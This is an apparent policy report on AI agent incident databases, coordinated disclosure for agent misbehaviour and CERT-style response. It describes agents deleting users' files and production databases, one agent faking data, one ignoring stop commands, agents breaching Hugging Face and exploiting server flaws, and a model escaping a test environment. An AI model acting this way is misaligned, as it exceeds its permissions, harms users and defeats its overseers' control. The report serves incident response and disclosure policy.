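Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but because of the same problem, we can't tell from these records. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records about simple assistants, 8% where a person had to approve the agent's actions, 24% for partly autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But over half of the records on fully autonomous agents come from real attacks and failures, compared with 7 of the 83 on assistants. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue, as if every group had the same mix of sources, they got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

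The study discloses that Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which might have tempted them to count every demonstration as an incident. It is somewhat reassuring that they left demonstrations out, but the same commercial interest could still have influenced what they chose to search and include.

### Working through the entry on the GPT-5.6 deletions

An investigator looking into the GPT-5.6 Sol deletions of July 2026 would begin by asking what each user had requested, which product and settings they used, what the agent was allowed to touch, and which command did the damage. The OECD monitor's entry on the deletions has a two-sentence summary, a paragraph explaining why the monitor labelled them an incident, and these fields:

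- **Principles:** safety; privacy and data governance
- **Industry:** IT infrastructure and hosting
- **Affected stakeholders:** consumers; business
- **Harm type:** economic or property
- **Severity:** AI incident
- **AI system task:** content generation

The severity field gives no information beyond the fact that this was an incident, and "content generation" is a poor description of deleting a database. The OECD identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol, but almost everything else an investigator would ask for is missing.

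The AI Incident Database has separate records for two of the victims. In *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer was using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a highly autonomous mode. During a cleanup task, a subordinate agent got a folder path wrong and deleted most of the files in his home directory. In *Incident 1672*, the engineer Bruno Lemos had asked for sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup step. The address listed for the test database was actually that of his live database, so the cleanup emptied a table there.

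| What an investigator would need | OECD entry | AI Incident Database records |
|---|---|---|
| Date of each deletion | Absent | 10 and 13 July 2026 |
| Product and mode | Model only | Codex in both; the mode in Shumer's case |
| What the user asked for | Absent | Present |
| The destructive command | Absent | Present |
| Full permissions and isolation settings | Absent | Absent |
| Exact model build, instructions and logs | Absent | Absent |
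| Number of users affected | "Multiple developers" | One named user per record |

The missing settings mattered. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote that most of the deletions the company had investigated happened when users gave Codex full access and ran it without a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what a program can reach. The model would try to create a temporary folder by redirecting the setting that holds the location of the user's home directory, and then delete the real home directory by mistake.

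That account fits Shumer's loss but not Lemos's. A sandbox might have saved Shumer's files, whereas Lemos needed a test address that did not lead to live data. The hosting firm would need to know this before changing anything, but the OECD's entry merges the two causes into one, a model that deletes things.

The monitor's entries can be more detailed when the news coverage is. In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform. The summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) includes the product, the model (Claude Opus 4.6) and the length of the outage (30 hours). Those details presumably came from the articles, since Kumar and colleagues found that the OECD's documented fields do not explicitly cover how an agent caused harm.

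### Which incidents appear, and how soon

Once a case is in the news, the monitor is quick. It runs daily and looks at events from the previous one to four days. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) is dated 19 July 2025, within days of the deletion. The Hugging Face intrusion was in the monitor four days after Hugging Face announced it, and in the AI Incident Database after six. (Editors created that record on 22 July, according to AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1604* (2026), the Japanese version of the page.)

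The monitor then added at least ten more entries between 20 July and 6 September that describe the same intrusion or its consequences. Some contain something new, such as OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), about the pause that followed. Others are just later news about the same break-in. The monitor attaches articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that it will probably misclassify later ones as separate events. This limit works better for a short event, such as a car crash, than for an investigation that goes on for two months.

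The software also writes each summary only once, when it adds the entry. The earliest of the ten, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), does not mention OpenAI, because nobody had yet connected it to the breach. Another, OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dates the break-in to 22 July, nine days after it ended. By contrast, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* gathers 12 reports in a single record, with an editor's timeline that runs from early July to 25 September, when outside researchers published a technical reconstruction.

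Human editors take longer to add cases that attract less attention. In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, and ignored commands to stop. The case received its number in a batch that *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) dates to May, June and July. In another case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped a test environment and posted details of how it had done so on public websites. The AI Incident Database dates that event to 7 April, but its number, 1613, falls among those assigned in late July.

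| Incident | How the databases filed it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Replit database, July 2025 | OECD monitor: an entry. Agent Incident Registry: one record | OECD: within days |
| OpenClaw emails, February 2026 | AI Incident Database: one record | At least two months after the event |
| Mythos Preview posts, April 2026 | AI Incident Database: one record | About 15 weeks after the recorded date |
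| PocketOS database, April 2026 | OECD monitor: an entry | Entry dated 27 April |
| GPT-5.6 Sol deletions, July 2026 | OECD monitor: one entry for several users. AI Incident Database: two records | AI Incident Database: at least two and a half weeks after each deletion |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OECD monitor: at least ten entries. AI Incident Database: one record | Four and six days after Hugging Face's announcement |
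| German wiki, active in June 2026 | OECD monitor: an entry that combines it with the Hugging Face attack | 6 September, within days of the first news reports |

For some incidents, the developer determines how early a public database can list them. No public database could have listed the June breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal before the prime minister announced it on 23 September, or the July tip to the Philadelphia police before Anthropic disclosed it in October. Both announcements came too late for the 4 September edition of the Agent Incident Registry.

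### Where the gaps come from

Most of the missing incidents were never made public. Shumer's complaint about his files drew 4.5 million views, according to one of the articles in his record. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* also reported an X post by another developer, Joey Kudish, who recovered from a similar deletion using backups. Neither of the AI Incident Database's two records names him, and a user who restored the files without posting about it would not appear in any database.

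The interests of a few people also affect which incidents the databases include. Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, added a cluster of manipulated election videos from Kosovo after deciding to work backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The Agent Incident Registry's curators searched in English. The OECD calls its monitor an "automated media discourse monitor", and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) accordingly analyses shifts in coverage.

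Even companies with full access to their own systems depend on people to notice problems. Yan and colleagues (2025) found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which Sidhu and colleagues take as evidence of systematic gaps in automated monitoring. The figure covers only detected incidents, and it concerns cloud services in general, so it may not hold for agents. It could easily be higher for them, because a monitor is unlikely to flag a command the agent is permitted to run. A company receives these people's reports through its support desk, but the public databases miss them unless the people also submit a report there or attract a journalist's attention.

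Near misses are even scarcer. Only 5 of the 92 failures in the Agent Incident Registry that involved no adversary did no harm. Agents surely come close to causing damage more often than that, but when an employee stops a deletion in time, no victim complains and reporters have little to write about. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

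The OECD monitor applies its "hazard" label to nearly anything worrying, so someone using it to search for near misses would have to read past many irrelevant entries. Recent hazards include Poland's purchase of military drones, an investor's warning about human extinction, and two entries on the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. The monitor also recorded a romance scam as an incident, even though Taiwanese bank staff stopped it before the victim lost any money and the OECD's own definition of an incident requires actual harm. It did the same with a supervised experiment in which an AI agent guided an injection into a mouse's brain and nobody reported any injury.

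Only the company running an agent knows how often it ran without trouble. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, according to Fortune (2026). That rate, about one incident per 47,000 runs, covers only one company's tests and depends on Anthropic having recognised every incident, but nobody could have calculated it from news reports.

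Logs and settings stay with the companies for the same reason. The Agent Incident Registry's forms have useful fields, but public articles seldom contain the information needed to fill them in. In 390 of its 487 records, the sources do not show whether a safeguard worked, and the agent's level of access to tools is listed as "unknown" in all 487.

The databases also differ in what they count as one incident. The AI Incident Database has three records for Anthropic's three test intrusions, including numbers 1627 and 1628 and a third in its *Internal Anthropic research test models*. The OECD covers all three in one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). But the OECD has ten entries for the Hugging Face intrusion, and the AI Incident Database has one. A researcher who counted those two episodes and the GPT-5.6 deletions would get at least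 12 incidents from the OECD and 6 from the AI Incident Database, and no single correction would reconcile the totals.

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure, or one model's failures across many deployments, should count as one incident or many. The AI Incident Database groups events with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the earliest reported case. Kudish's deletion would probably qualify as a variant of Shumer's. This grouping makes sense for someone looking for a cause to fix, but it works less well for measuring harm. The Agent Incident Registry gives a campaign one record however many people it affects, so a fault that wipes ten thousand computers can look no larger than a fault that wipes one.

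### The case for keeping them

The best argument for the databases is that companies do not control them. *Incident 1604* contains OpenAI's statements about the Hugging Face intrusion, Hugging Face's account, a Reuters report that the agents had compromised a customer of a second company, the outside researchers' reconstruction, and a *New York Times* article about employees whose security warnings OpenAI had ignored. A developer would be unlikely to include all of this in its own incident report. Atherton makes a similar argument for the Kosovo records, which preserve local reporting that international coverage had largely overlooked.

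This independence is limited because an editor can only file what somebody has disclosed. Sidhu and colleagues also credit public databases with pressuring developers to monitor their systems. That is plausible, but the databases' effect is hard to separate from the effect of the news. Anthropic began searching its old test runs because of OpenAI's disclosure, and would probably have done so without any database.

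The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, is drafting a scheme for members to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). These records could include the logs and permissions that the public databases lack. Because members would be reporting on themselves, an outside archive would still be useful for checking what they had left out.

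McGregor thinks careful companies should want governments to collect the figures. He told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*).

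## Does coordinated vulnerability disclosure work for faults of behaviour?

A hosting firm can learn from an incident database that agents have deleted other people's files, but the database won't get the fault repaired. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) gets weaknesses in software repaired by combining a private report with later publication. Security researchers and software companies have worked this way for about thirty years. Longpre and colleagues note that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have such a process, and that American civilian agencies must have one too.

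Model developers use CVD for the ordinary software around their models. An agent that misbehaves without anyone attacking it is a harder case.

### The normal course of a report

The *finder*, often an independent researcher, discovers the weakness. The *vendor* makes the product and has to repair it, and users then have to install the repair. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if several vendors' products share the weakness, the finder can ask a coordinating body to step in.

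Two international standards cover the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 deals with its contact with outsiders, meaning how it receives reports and publishes warnings. ISO/IEC 30111 deals with the work in between, when the vendor checks a report, develops a repair and releases it. Together they give roughly these steps:

1. The finder sends a private report, with the affected versions and instructions for making the fault happen.
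2. The vendor acknowledges the report. In its CVE assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) aims to do this within three business days.
3. The vendor's engineers validate the report, usually by reproducing the fault, and judge how serious it is.
4. They write and test a fix.
5. Until the fix is ready, both sides keep the details secret. This period is the embargo.
6. The vendor publishes an advisory, which tells users what is wrong and what to install, along with a CVE identifier.

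Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of security weaknesses that MITRE, an American non-profit, has run since 1999. MITRE authorises many vendors, including OpenAI, to number the weaknesses in their own products. A vendor can reserve a number during the embargo so that everyone working on the problem uses the same name for it. Once the record is public, a company's security software can check it against the company's installed programs, so the company doesn't have to follow every vendor's announcements.

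Disclosure deadlines exist because vendors used to ignore reports. In the 1990s, researchers tired of waiting began publishing full details immediately, which got vendors' attention but also gave attackers instructions before anyone had a patch. Fixed deadlines were the compromise. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for weaknesses in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that disclosure greatly sped up the release of patches.

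### A server flaw and a careless agent

Suppose a researcher reports two faults. The first is in a file-server program that thousands of companies run on their own machines. Anyone who adds certain characters to a web address can read other customers' files. The second is in a coding agent. The researcher asked it to tidy a project but keep a folder called "clients", and it deleted that folder in 4 of 60 attempts.

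The server report is easy to handle. An engineer pastes in the address, sees files that should be private, and reserves a CVE number. Six weeks later the vendor releases a new version and publishes an advisory.

A researcher who wants to report an agent's misbehaviour may have nowhere to send the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reports. Only 8% of companies that provide models lacked one, so the researcher can probably submit a report to the model's developer, but the developer must still agree that its subject is in scope.

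OpenAI's CVE policy covers technical weaknesses that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. It excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities which include behavior or content" and directs those reports to other channels. The exclusion is defensible because the CVE definition of a vulnerability requires a weakness that someone can exploit, and an agent can misbehave without anyone exploiting a weakness. OpenAI also generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for problems on its own servers, where its hosted models run, so even a deliberate attack on such a model might leave no CVE entry for a deployer's security software to find.

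Other companies set similar limits. In the policies Piao and colleagues studied, every mention of unauthorised data access put it in scope, but only 3 of 11 mentions of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and 1 of 7 mentions of hallucination did so. Some vendors excluded problems because they were expected behaviour, some because nobody could reproduce them consistently, and two because patching was impossible. A vendor could reject the agent report on all three grounds.

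In March 2026 OpenAI began to accept more of these reports through its Safety Bug Bounty. The programme covers harmful actions by OpenAI's agents even if no security weakness is involved, provided that the harm is "plausible and material" (OpenAI, 2026). A deleted client folder should qualify. Finders can receive up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems, according to SecurityWeek.

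The word "consistently" may rule out the agent report. If the agent deletes the folder once in 15 attempts, an engineer who tries ten times has about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. When a report describes an attacker hijacking an agent with planted text, OpenAI requires the behaviour to recur at least half the time. That is strict even for an attack, since an attacker can keep trying. It would make little sense for an accident, because within a morning a busy deployer will encounter a fault that occurs once in 15 tasks. OpenAI doesn't state this threshold for other harmful actions, but an engineer accustomed to it may still consider 4 deletions in 60 attempts too few.

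The agent may also have changed before anyone investigates a fault. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that users of a hosted model usually can't see which version they have and can't reproduce a problem once it has been fixed.

If the engineer does see the deletion, someone has to take responsibility for it. The fault could lie in the model, in the coding tool that another company built around it, or in the permissions the deployer granted. The July 2026 deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol looked much the same to users but had at least two causes. Companies may also struggle to decide which of their own teams should handle such a problem. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, cite research in which teams tended to assume that security was another team's responsibility, and argue that AI makes this easier because the origin of a fault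 is hard to prove.

Duplicates are hard to identify for the same reason. Two reports about the server are duplicates if they lead to the same faulty code. Suppose the researcher gives two rival agents the same task and they also delete the folder. That could be one flaw or three, but the researcher has to file three reports either way, because developers don't normally pass reports on to each other. Longpre and colleagues found that only two of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed ask whether the finder has already gone public. A developer might therefore not know that a competitor's embargo is about to end.

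It is also harder to say when a fault of behaviour is fixed. The new version of the file server blocks the bad address, whereas retraining might reduce the agent's deletions from one in 15 to one in 500, which is a great improvement but still a fault. Since an embargo normally lasts until there is a fix, the developer could keep the report secret indefinitely. A deadline of 45 or 90 days would avoid this by ending the embargo whether or not the fault is fixed.

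| Step | Server flaw | Agent that deletes a folder |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The vendor's security address | A security form may reject it; a safety form may accept it |
| Acknowledgement | Within days | Within days, if it reaches the right form |
| Validation | One attempt | Dozens of attempts, on a model that may have changed |
| Fix | A patch from the vendor | Retraining, different instructions or narrower permissions, possibly from three companies |
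| Embargo | Ends with the patch or at the deadline | No agreed end |
| Public record | An advisory and a CVE identifier | Whatever the developer decides to publish |

Coordinated disclosure can work for some faults of behaviour. In 2023, researchers found that a certain kind of prompt made ChatGPT repeat passages from its training data. The researchers told OpenAI privately, waited the customary 90 days and then published, according to Cattell and colleagues. They had a reliable way to trigger the fault, which is missing in the case of the deleted folder, and leaked data is a harm that security teams already recognise.

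### Proposals for disclosing AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues proposed changing what a finder has to prove. People expect a spam filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email has little use. They therefore defined a *flaw* as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of a model. The developer would publish that intent, with measurable claims where possible. A finder would submit inputs and outputs that contradict it, and could appeal to an independent panel if the developer rejected the report. A system would store the examples and rerun them periodically to check whether a later version of the model had reintroduced the flaw.

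The coding agent's developer might state that in fewer than one task in 10,000 the agent deletes files the user has asked it to keep. Four in 60 would then be a clear violation. The weakness of the scheme is that the developer writes the standard, so a developer that promises nothing can't be found in violation. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which requires the developer to accept reports about any purpose that enough people use the model for, even if the developer never advertised it.

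Coordinated disclosure for faults of behaviour had a trial in August 2024, when 495 people at the hacking conference DEF CON looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They filed 200 reports in two days. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), the judges sent most reports back at the first check, often because they showed one bad answer to a known kind of attack when the judges wanted evidence of a pattern. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for a striking single example, alongside $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants could produce jailbreaks so quickly that by the end of the first day jailbreaks no longer qualified for the $50 prize.

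One security engineer was annoyed by the rejections at first, but learned to demonstrate patterns and earned $2,350. Finders can evidently learn to produce statistical evidence, although this one talked repeatedly with the judges, which a web form doesn't allow. The trial also ran into the ownership problem. While reviewing reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo to its separate filter more loosely than expected. When the filter flagged a request, it sent OLMo an instruction to refuse instead of blocking the answer directly. Reports that seemed to be about the model were partly about this connection, which participants couldn't see.

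*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper led by Longpre, focused more on getting reports to the right people. It called for standard report forms, legal protection for finders, and a shared centre that passes reports on. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a centre could work. For example, Meta might subscribe to every report tagged with its model Llama 3.3, while a government agency might subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.

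FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, is a working version of part of this. Its form has six required fields. Reporters state early on whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and FLARE-AI can then send the same report to several developers, databases and coordinating bodies. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the 49 experts who advised on it. The researcher would no longer have to file three times, but FLARE-AI can't make a developer act on a report, and nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

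Bieringer and colleagues are more pessimistic, and think applying existing reporting methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". They argue that nearly all models share the same broad weaknesses, so people learn little from a list of them, and it would be more useful to record which ones attackers exploit. A developer that can't reveal its model could demonstrate the cause of a flaw on a public one. Because many flaws have no dependable fix, organisations could collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, giving developers time to prepare.

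Batches suit a collection of malicious prompts but would be a poor way to handle the deleted folder, because deployers would keep losing files while they waited for the next release. The paper covers only incidents that an attacker causes. "Doomed" is also too strong, since the ChatGPT training-data report went through the ordinary process. CVD's private channel and deadline can work for faults of behaviour, but validation and the public record need to change more.

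Companies have adopted the parts of these proposals that cover receiving and assessing reports. By August 2025, Piao and colleagues counted nine that actively invited reports about AI and gave researchers clear guidance, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Some have a separate channel for such reports, and four have their own severity scales for them. OpenAI launched a safety bounty in 2026. A shared public record of the results is much less developed, and in June 2026 Longpre and colleagues still judged flaw reporting for AI "decades behind" its software equivalent.

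### Protecting outside researchers

To show that an agent deletes a folder once in 15 tasks, a researcher has to give it many chances to do so, which the developer may regard as abuse. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued that AI companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrated flaws. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish or sue people who report in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer of foundation models that offered outside researchers comprehensive protection.

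Piao and colleagues give more encouraging figures. Of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI, 67% contained some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that did not. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a safe harbour clause can protect someone who finds a server flaw without protecting someone who provokes a model into bad behaviour.

American law has a similar gap. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The announcement concerned security research, and it doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, introduced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can make to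 people who test their AI systems. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to cover AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as security.

However, a company can give permission to test only its own systems. A researcher who wants to test whether an agent would break into a clinic's website needs the clinic's consent, whatever the agent's developer has promised. So OpenAI's safety bounty requires people who test its agents' connections to outside services to obey those services' terms. Researchers will probably have to study the most worrying behaviour on imitation websites.

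### When the developer has to tell outsiders

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is usually designed for cases where an outsider finds a fault and the vendor repairs it. But an AI agent's developer may learn of a weakness in someone else's system because the agent has just exploited it.

OpenAI already had a procedure for reporting such weaknesses when the Hugging Face incident happened. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer checks each report before OpenAI sends it privately to the software's maker. OpenAI does not commit to a publication deadline, but it may publish, or inform a coordinating body, if the maker doesn't respond or if someone is already exploiting the weakness.

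The policy worked fairly well for JFrog, which makes Artifactory, the server program OpenAI's agents compromised. OpenAI reported the first flaw on 6 July 2026, the day after its responders discovered the damage. The two companies later worked together to reproduce the problems and check the patches. JFrog released a fix for all its customers, but those running Artifactory on their own machines had to install it themselves. Several CVE entries for Artifactory appeared on 27 July, at least three of them crediting OpenAI researchers, according to *Before the Hugging Face Breach*. They appeared 21 days after the first report, within the 45-day deadline.

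JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure as immediate, which is fair if we count from when the security responders understood what they had found. But agents had been exploiting the flaw since 26 June, ten days before the report. They had used a different Artifactory flaw to reach the internet on 26 May, 41 days before the report, and an internal team had seen agents online without permission at about that time. Had someone treated that sighting as evidence of a software flaw, JFrog could have begun work in May. A company that has no good way to escalate strange behaviour can therefore also report ordinary vulnerabilities late.

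A CVE entry also could not have covered everything that went wrong. The agents created their original message board without exploiting a flaw. They left notes on the server using login details that OpenAI had given them to fetch software. Any company that gives its agents a shared place to write could face the same problem, and no upgrade would prevent it. JFrog warned in an update to its blog post on 5 August that agents can turn even a leftover upload credential into shared memory, but a customer who installed the patch and didn't read the blog would have missed the warning.

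OpenAI's outbound policy also covers only weaknesses in software. It has no procedure for telling an organisation that an agent has broken in, taken files or filled its wiki with notes. This may help explain why the email to Services Australia described a "security vulnerability" when the more urgent news was an intrusion. The policy calls for validated reports, with steps for reproducing the weakness where possible. That is sensible when the recipient has to write a patch, but if an agent has already been inside the recipient's system, the requirement is a reason to send a short warning first and the validated report afterwards.

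### Does publication teach misuse?

Publishing a weakness informs attackers as well as users, and agents can now act on the information themselves. Publication helped the attacker in an incident that OpenAI reported. On 19 July, according to the company, its agents noticed that a machine they were running on had a recently published Linux weakness, fetched the attack code for it, adapted it and took control of the machine.

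But the same agents had also found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory without help from any publication. Secrecy protects users only while attackers can't find the weakness on their own, and capable models shorten that time.

The objection is strongest for jailbreaks and planted instructions, because a deployer can't patch the model and an attacker can copy a working prompt in seconds. An advisory could still name the affected agent and recommend a safer setting while leaving out the prompt. Storing the full reports in one place would also attract attackers, because the reports describe unfixed flaws. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to keep no copies of reports for this reason.

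The case for an embargo is much weaker for accidents. An agent that deletes folders on its own can do harm without an attacker, so keeping the fault secret mainly stops deployers from protecting themselves. They could remove the agent's permission to delete on the day they heard about the fault. In July 2026, within about a week of Matt Shumer losing his files, OpenAI explained most of the GPT-5.6 deletions it had investigated. His complaint had drawn millions of views by then, and no embargo had delayed the warning. Someone without Shumer's audience would need a formal way to report a fault that was nearly as fast. For accidental faults, the embargo should therefore last days at most, unless an attacker could easily trigger the same behaviour.

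Software maintainers were also starting to doubt embargoes. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, an open-source maintainer, described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models to search for weaknesses. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find whatever a model had found, and to stop handling such reports in secret. Another worry was that maintainers who use public AI services to write a patch might leak the weakness into those services' training data. Walton (2026) quoted Stanley's message in a reply, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, and passed on Anthropic's suggestion that models could also sort reports, remove duplicates and draft patches, adding that this would be safe only for projects with very thorough tests.

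Governments have a similar problem on a larger scale. Melissa Hathaway argues that models now find weaknesses faster than people can repair them, and she calls for large-scale coordinated patching and investment in automated repair. Schneier (2026) posted the abstract of her article in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*.

Reports of faults of behaviour would be harder to clear from such a backlog. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each of their 200 reports to a small peer review, and they had a team of specialists in the room. Walton's condition is also harder to meet. A developer can test that a bad web address no longer works on a file server, but one who retrains an agent to stop deleting one folder must also check that it still deletes the clutter it is supposed to delete.

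## Does AI need an equivalent of the computer emergency response team?

Coordinated disclosure works best when one person has found one fault and knows which company can repair it. Incidents are often less clear-cut. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face spent several days dealing with opposite ends of an intrusion without realising it was the same one. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) exist for situations like this.

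### From the Morris worm to today's teams

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. Morris said he had not meant to cause damage, but the program kept reinfecting the same machines until they could do little but run copies of it. The usual estimate is that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the network, though that number began as a guess.

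Programmers at Berkeley and MIT analysed the worm and had repairs ready within a day or two. Getting the repairs to everyone else was harder, because administrators had to rely on colleagues they knew, and many had disconnected their machines from the network that carried the emailed instructions. Within weeks, the US military's research agency paid Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to set up a permanent centre that anyone could call. This was the first CERT, now known as the CERT Coordination Center.

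Governments and companies then set up their own teams, and several layers now overlap. A *product security team* handles faults in its company's products. A *national team* helps organisations in its country and is the point of contact for teams abroad. In Australia, this is part of the Australian Signals Directorate's job. The national and company teams find each other through *FIRST*, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which they founded in 1990 after a second worm spread while they were working separately. Industries such as banking and health care also have *information sharing and analysis centres* (ISACs). A bank under attack tells its ISAC, which can remove the bank's name and warn the others.

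### What a coordinator does

A coordinator's most basic asset is a directory of people who can act, with telephone numbers that work at night. For agent incidents, it should list someone at each developer who can recognise the company's own runs from a network address or account name and has the authority to stop them. Developers need contacts too, because their agents could affect almost any organisation, including a wiki run by volunteers. A developer can't keep a contact for every website, but it could keep one for each national response team.

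Coordinators also link reports that have the same cause. In ordinary security work, they compare software versions, malicious files and the addresses that attacks came from. For AI agents, they would compare the model, the product built on it, the settings and, most importantly, the sequence of commands. Matt Shumer and Bruno Lemos lost data to the same model in the same coding tool, but for different reasons. A coordinator that matched their reports by model alone would have sent one of them the wrong advice.

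If a weakness affects several vendors, a coordinator gets them to agree on one timetable for disclosure, because the first vendor to publish exposes the other vendors' customers. This carries over well to attacks on agents. For example, if a sentence hidden in a web page makes three companies' agents leak files, the coordinator can show all three the sentence, agree on a date with them and publish once. The coordinator has less to do when agents delete files by accident, because such faults need little or no embargo.

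Warnings are therefore the more useful service for accidents. A good warning would name the product and the risky setting, and explain what to switch off until a fix is available. Such a warning could have helped the hosting firm whose agent deleted the dental clinic's database.

Not everyone should see everything, so security teams mark what they send with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains. The labels would need no changes for agents:

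| Label | Who may see the information | Example from an agent incident |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | A working password that the agent copied, sent to the victim's responders |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation | Logs of the run that show how the victim's network is laid out |
| TLP:AMBER | The organisation, and clients who need it to protect themselves | A fault in an agent, which a hosting firm may explain to a clinic |
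| TLP:GREEN | The security community, but not the public | The hidden sentence that makes several agents leak files |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to take away an agent's permission to delete |

People agree to follow the Traffic Light Protocol, but nothing technical enforces it. This becomes a bigger problem when responders use AI themselves. Someone who pastes a log marked AMBER+STRICT into another company's chatbot has probably sent it outside the organisation.

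### Two incidents with a coordinator added

When Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July 2026, it knew that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was. Hugging Face and OpenAI did not connect the agent to OpenAI until 20 July. By then Hugging Face had come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

A coordinator could have sent that name to the security team at every large developer and asked whose server it was. OpenAI's staff would have recognised it quickly, since they had rebuilt the server earlier that month. It isn't clear when Hugging Face found the name, but if it had done so by the 16th, the two companies could have saved about four days. The break-in was over, so Hugging Face would have gained little beyond an earlier answer, but OpenAI might have stopped the related tests before agents in them read its stored secrets on 19 July.

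A coordinator would have helped less in May and June, when the early warnings did not reach the right people even within OpenAI, because an outside body cannot link reports that a company does not share.

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal is a simpler case. OpenAI emailed a public inbox, and the news took five days to reach the Australian Signals Directorate. A phone call from OpenAI to the Directorate could have removed nearly all of that delay. Someone used to taking such calls would also have asked whether anyone had already exploited the weakness, and the agency would have known from the start that it was dealing with an intrusion.

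Most of the delay came before the email, though. A coordinator could not have helped before OpenAI noticed the breach, but it might have shortened the 29 days OpenAI then spent finishing its investigation, if OpenAI had trusted it with unfinished findings. CERTs routinely accept incomplete reports, and a company that dealt with one regularly might have felt less need to wait.

### What exists in late 2026

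Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which founded the first CERT, set up the nearest equivalent for AI in 2023, the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, it began because researchers at the institute believed someone urgently needed to work out how to respond to attacks on AI. The team handles "threats and security incidents" that arise from advances in AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*.

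The public can now send reports to AISIRT through FLARE-AI, a form that Longpre and colleagues built. The form can send a report to the software that the CERT Coordination Center uses to connect people who find flaws with vendors. Staff from the Center and AISIRT review the report and, if they think it is warranted, contact the affected developers and the companies that have built on their models. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT's work, points out that somebody who finds a flaw in one model seldom checks whether other vendors' products share it, which AISIRT can do. The form accepts reports of any AI flaw or incident, but it is less clear what the team would do about an agent that deletes folders when nobody has attacked it.

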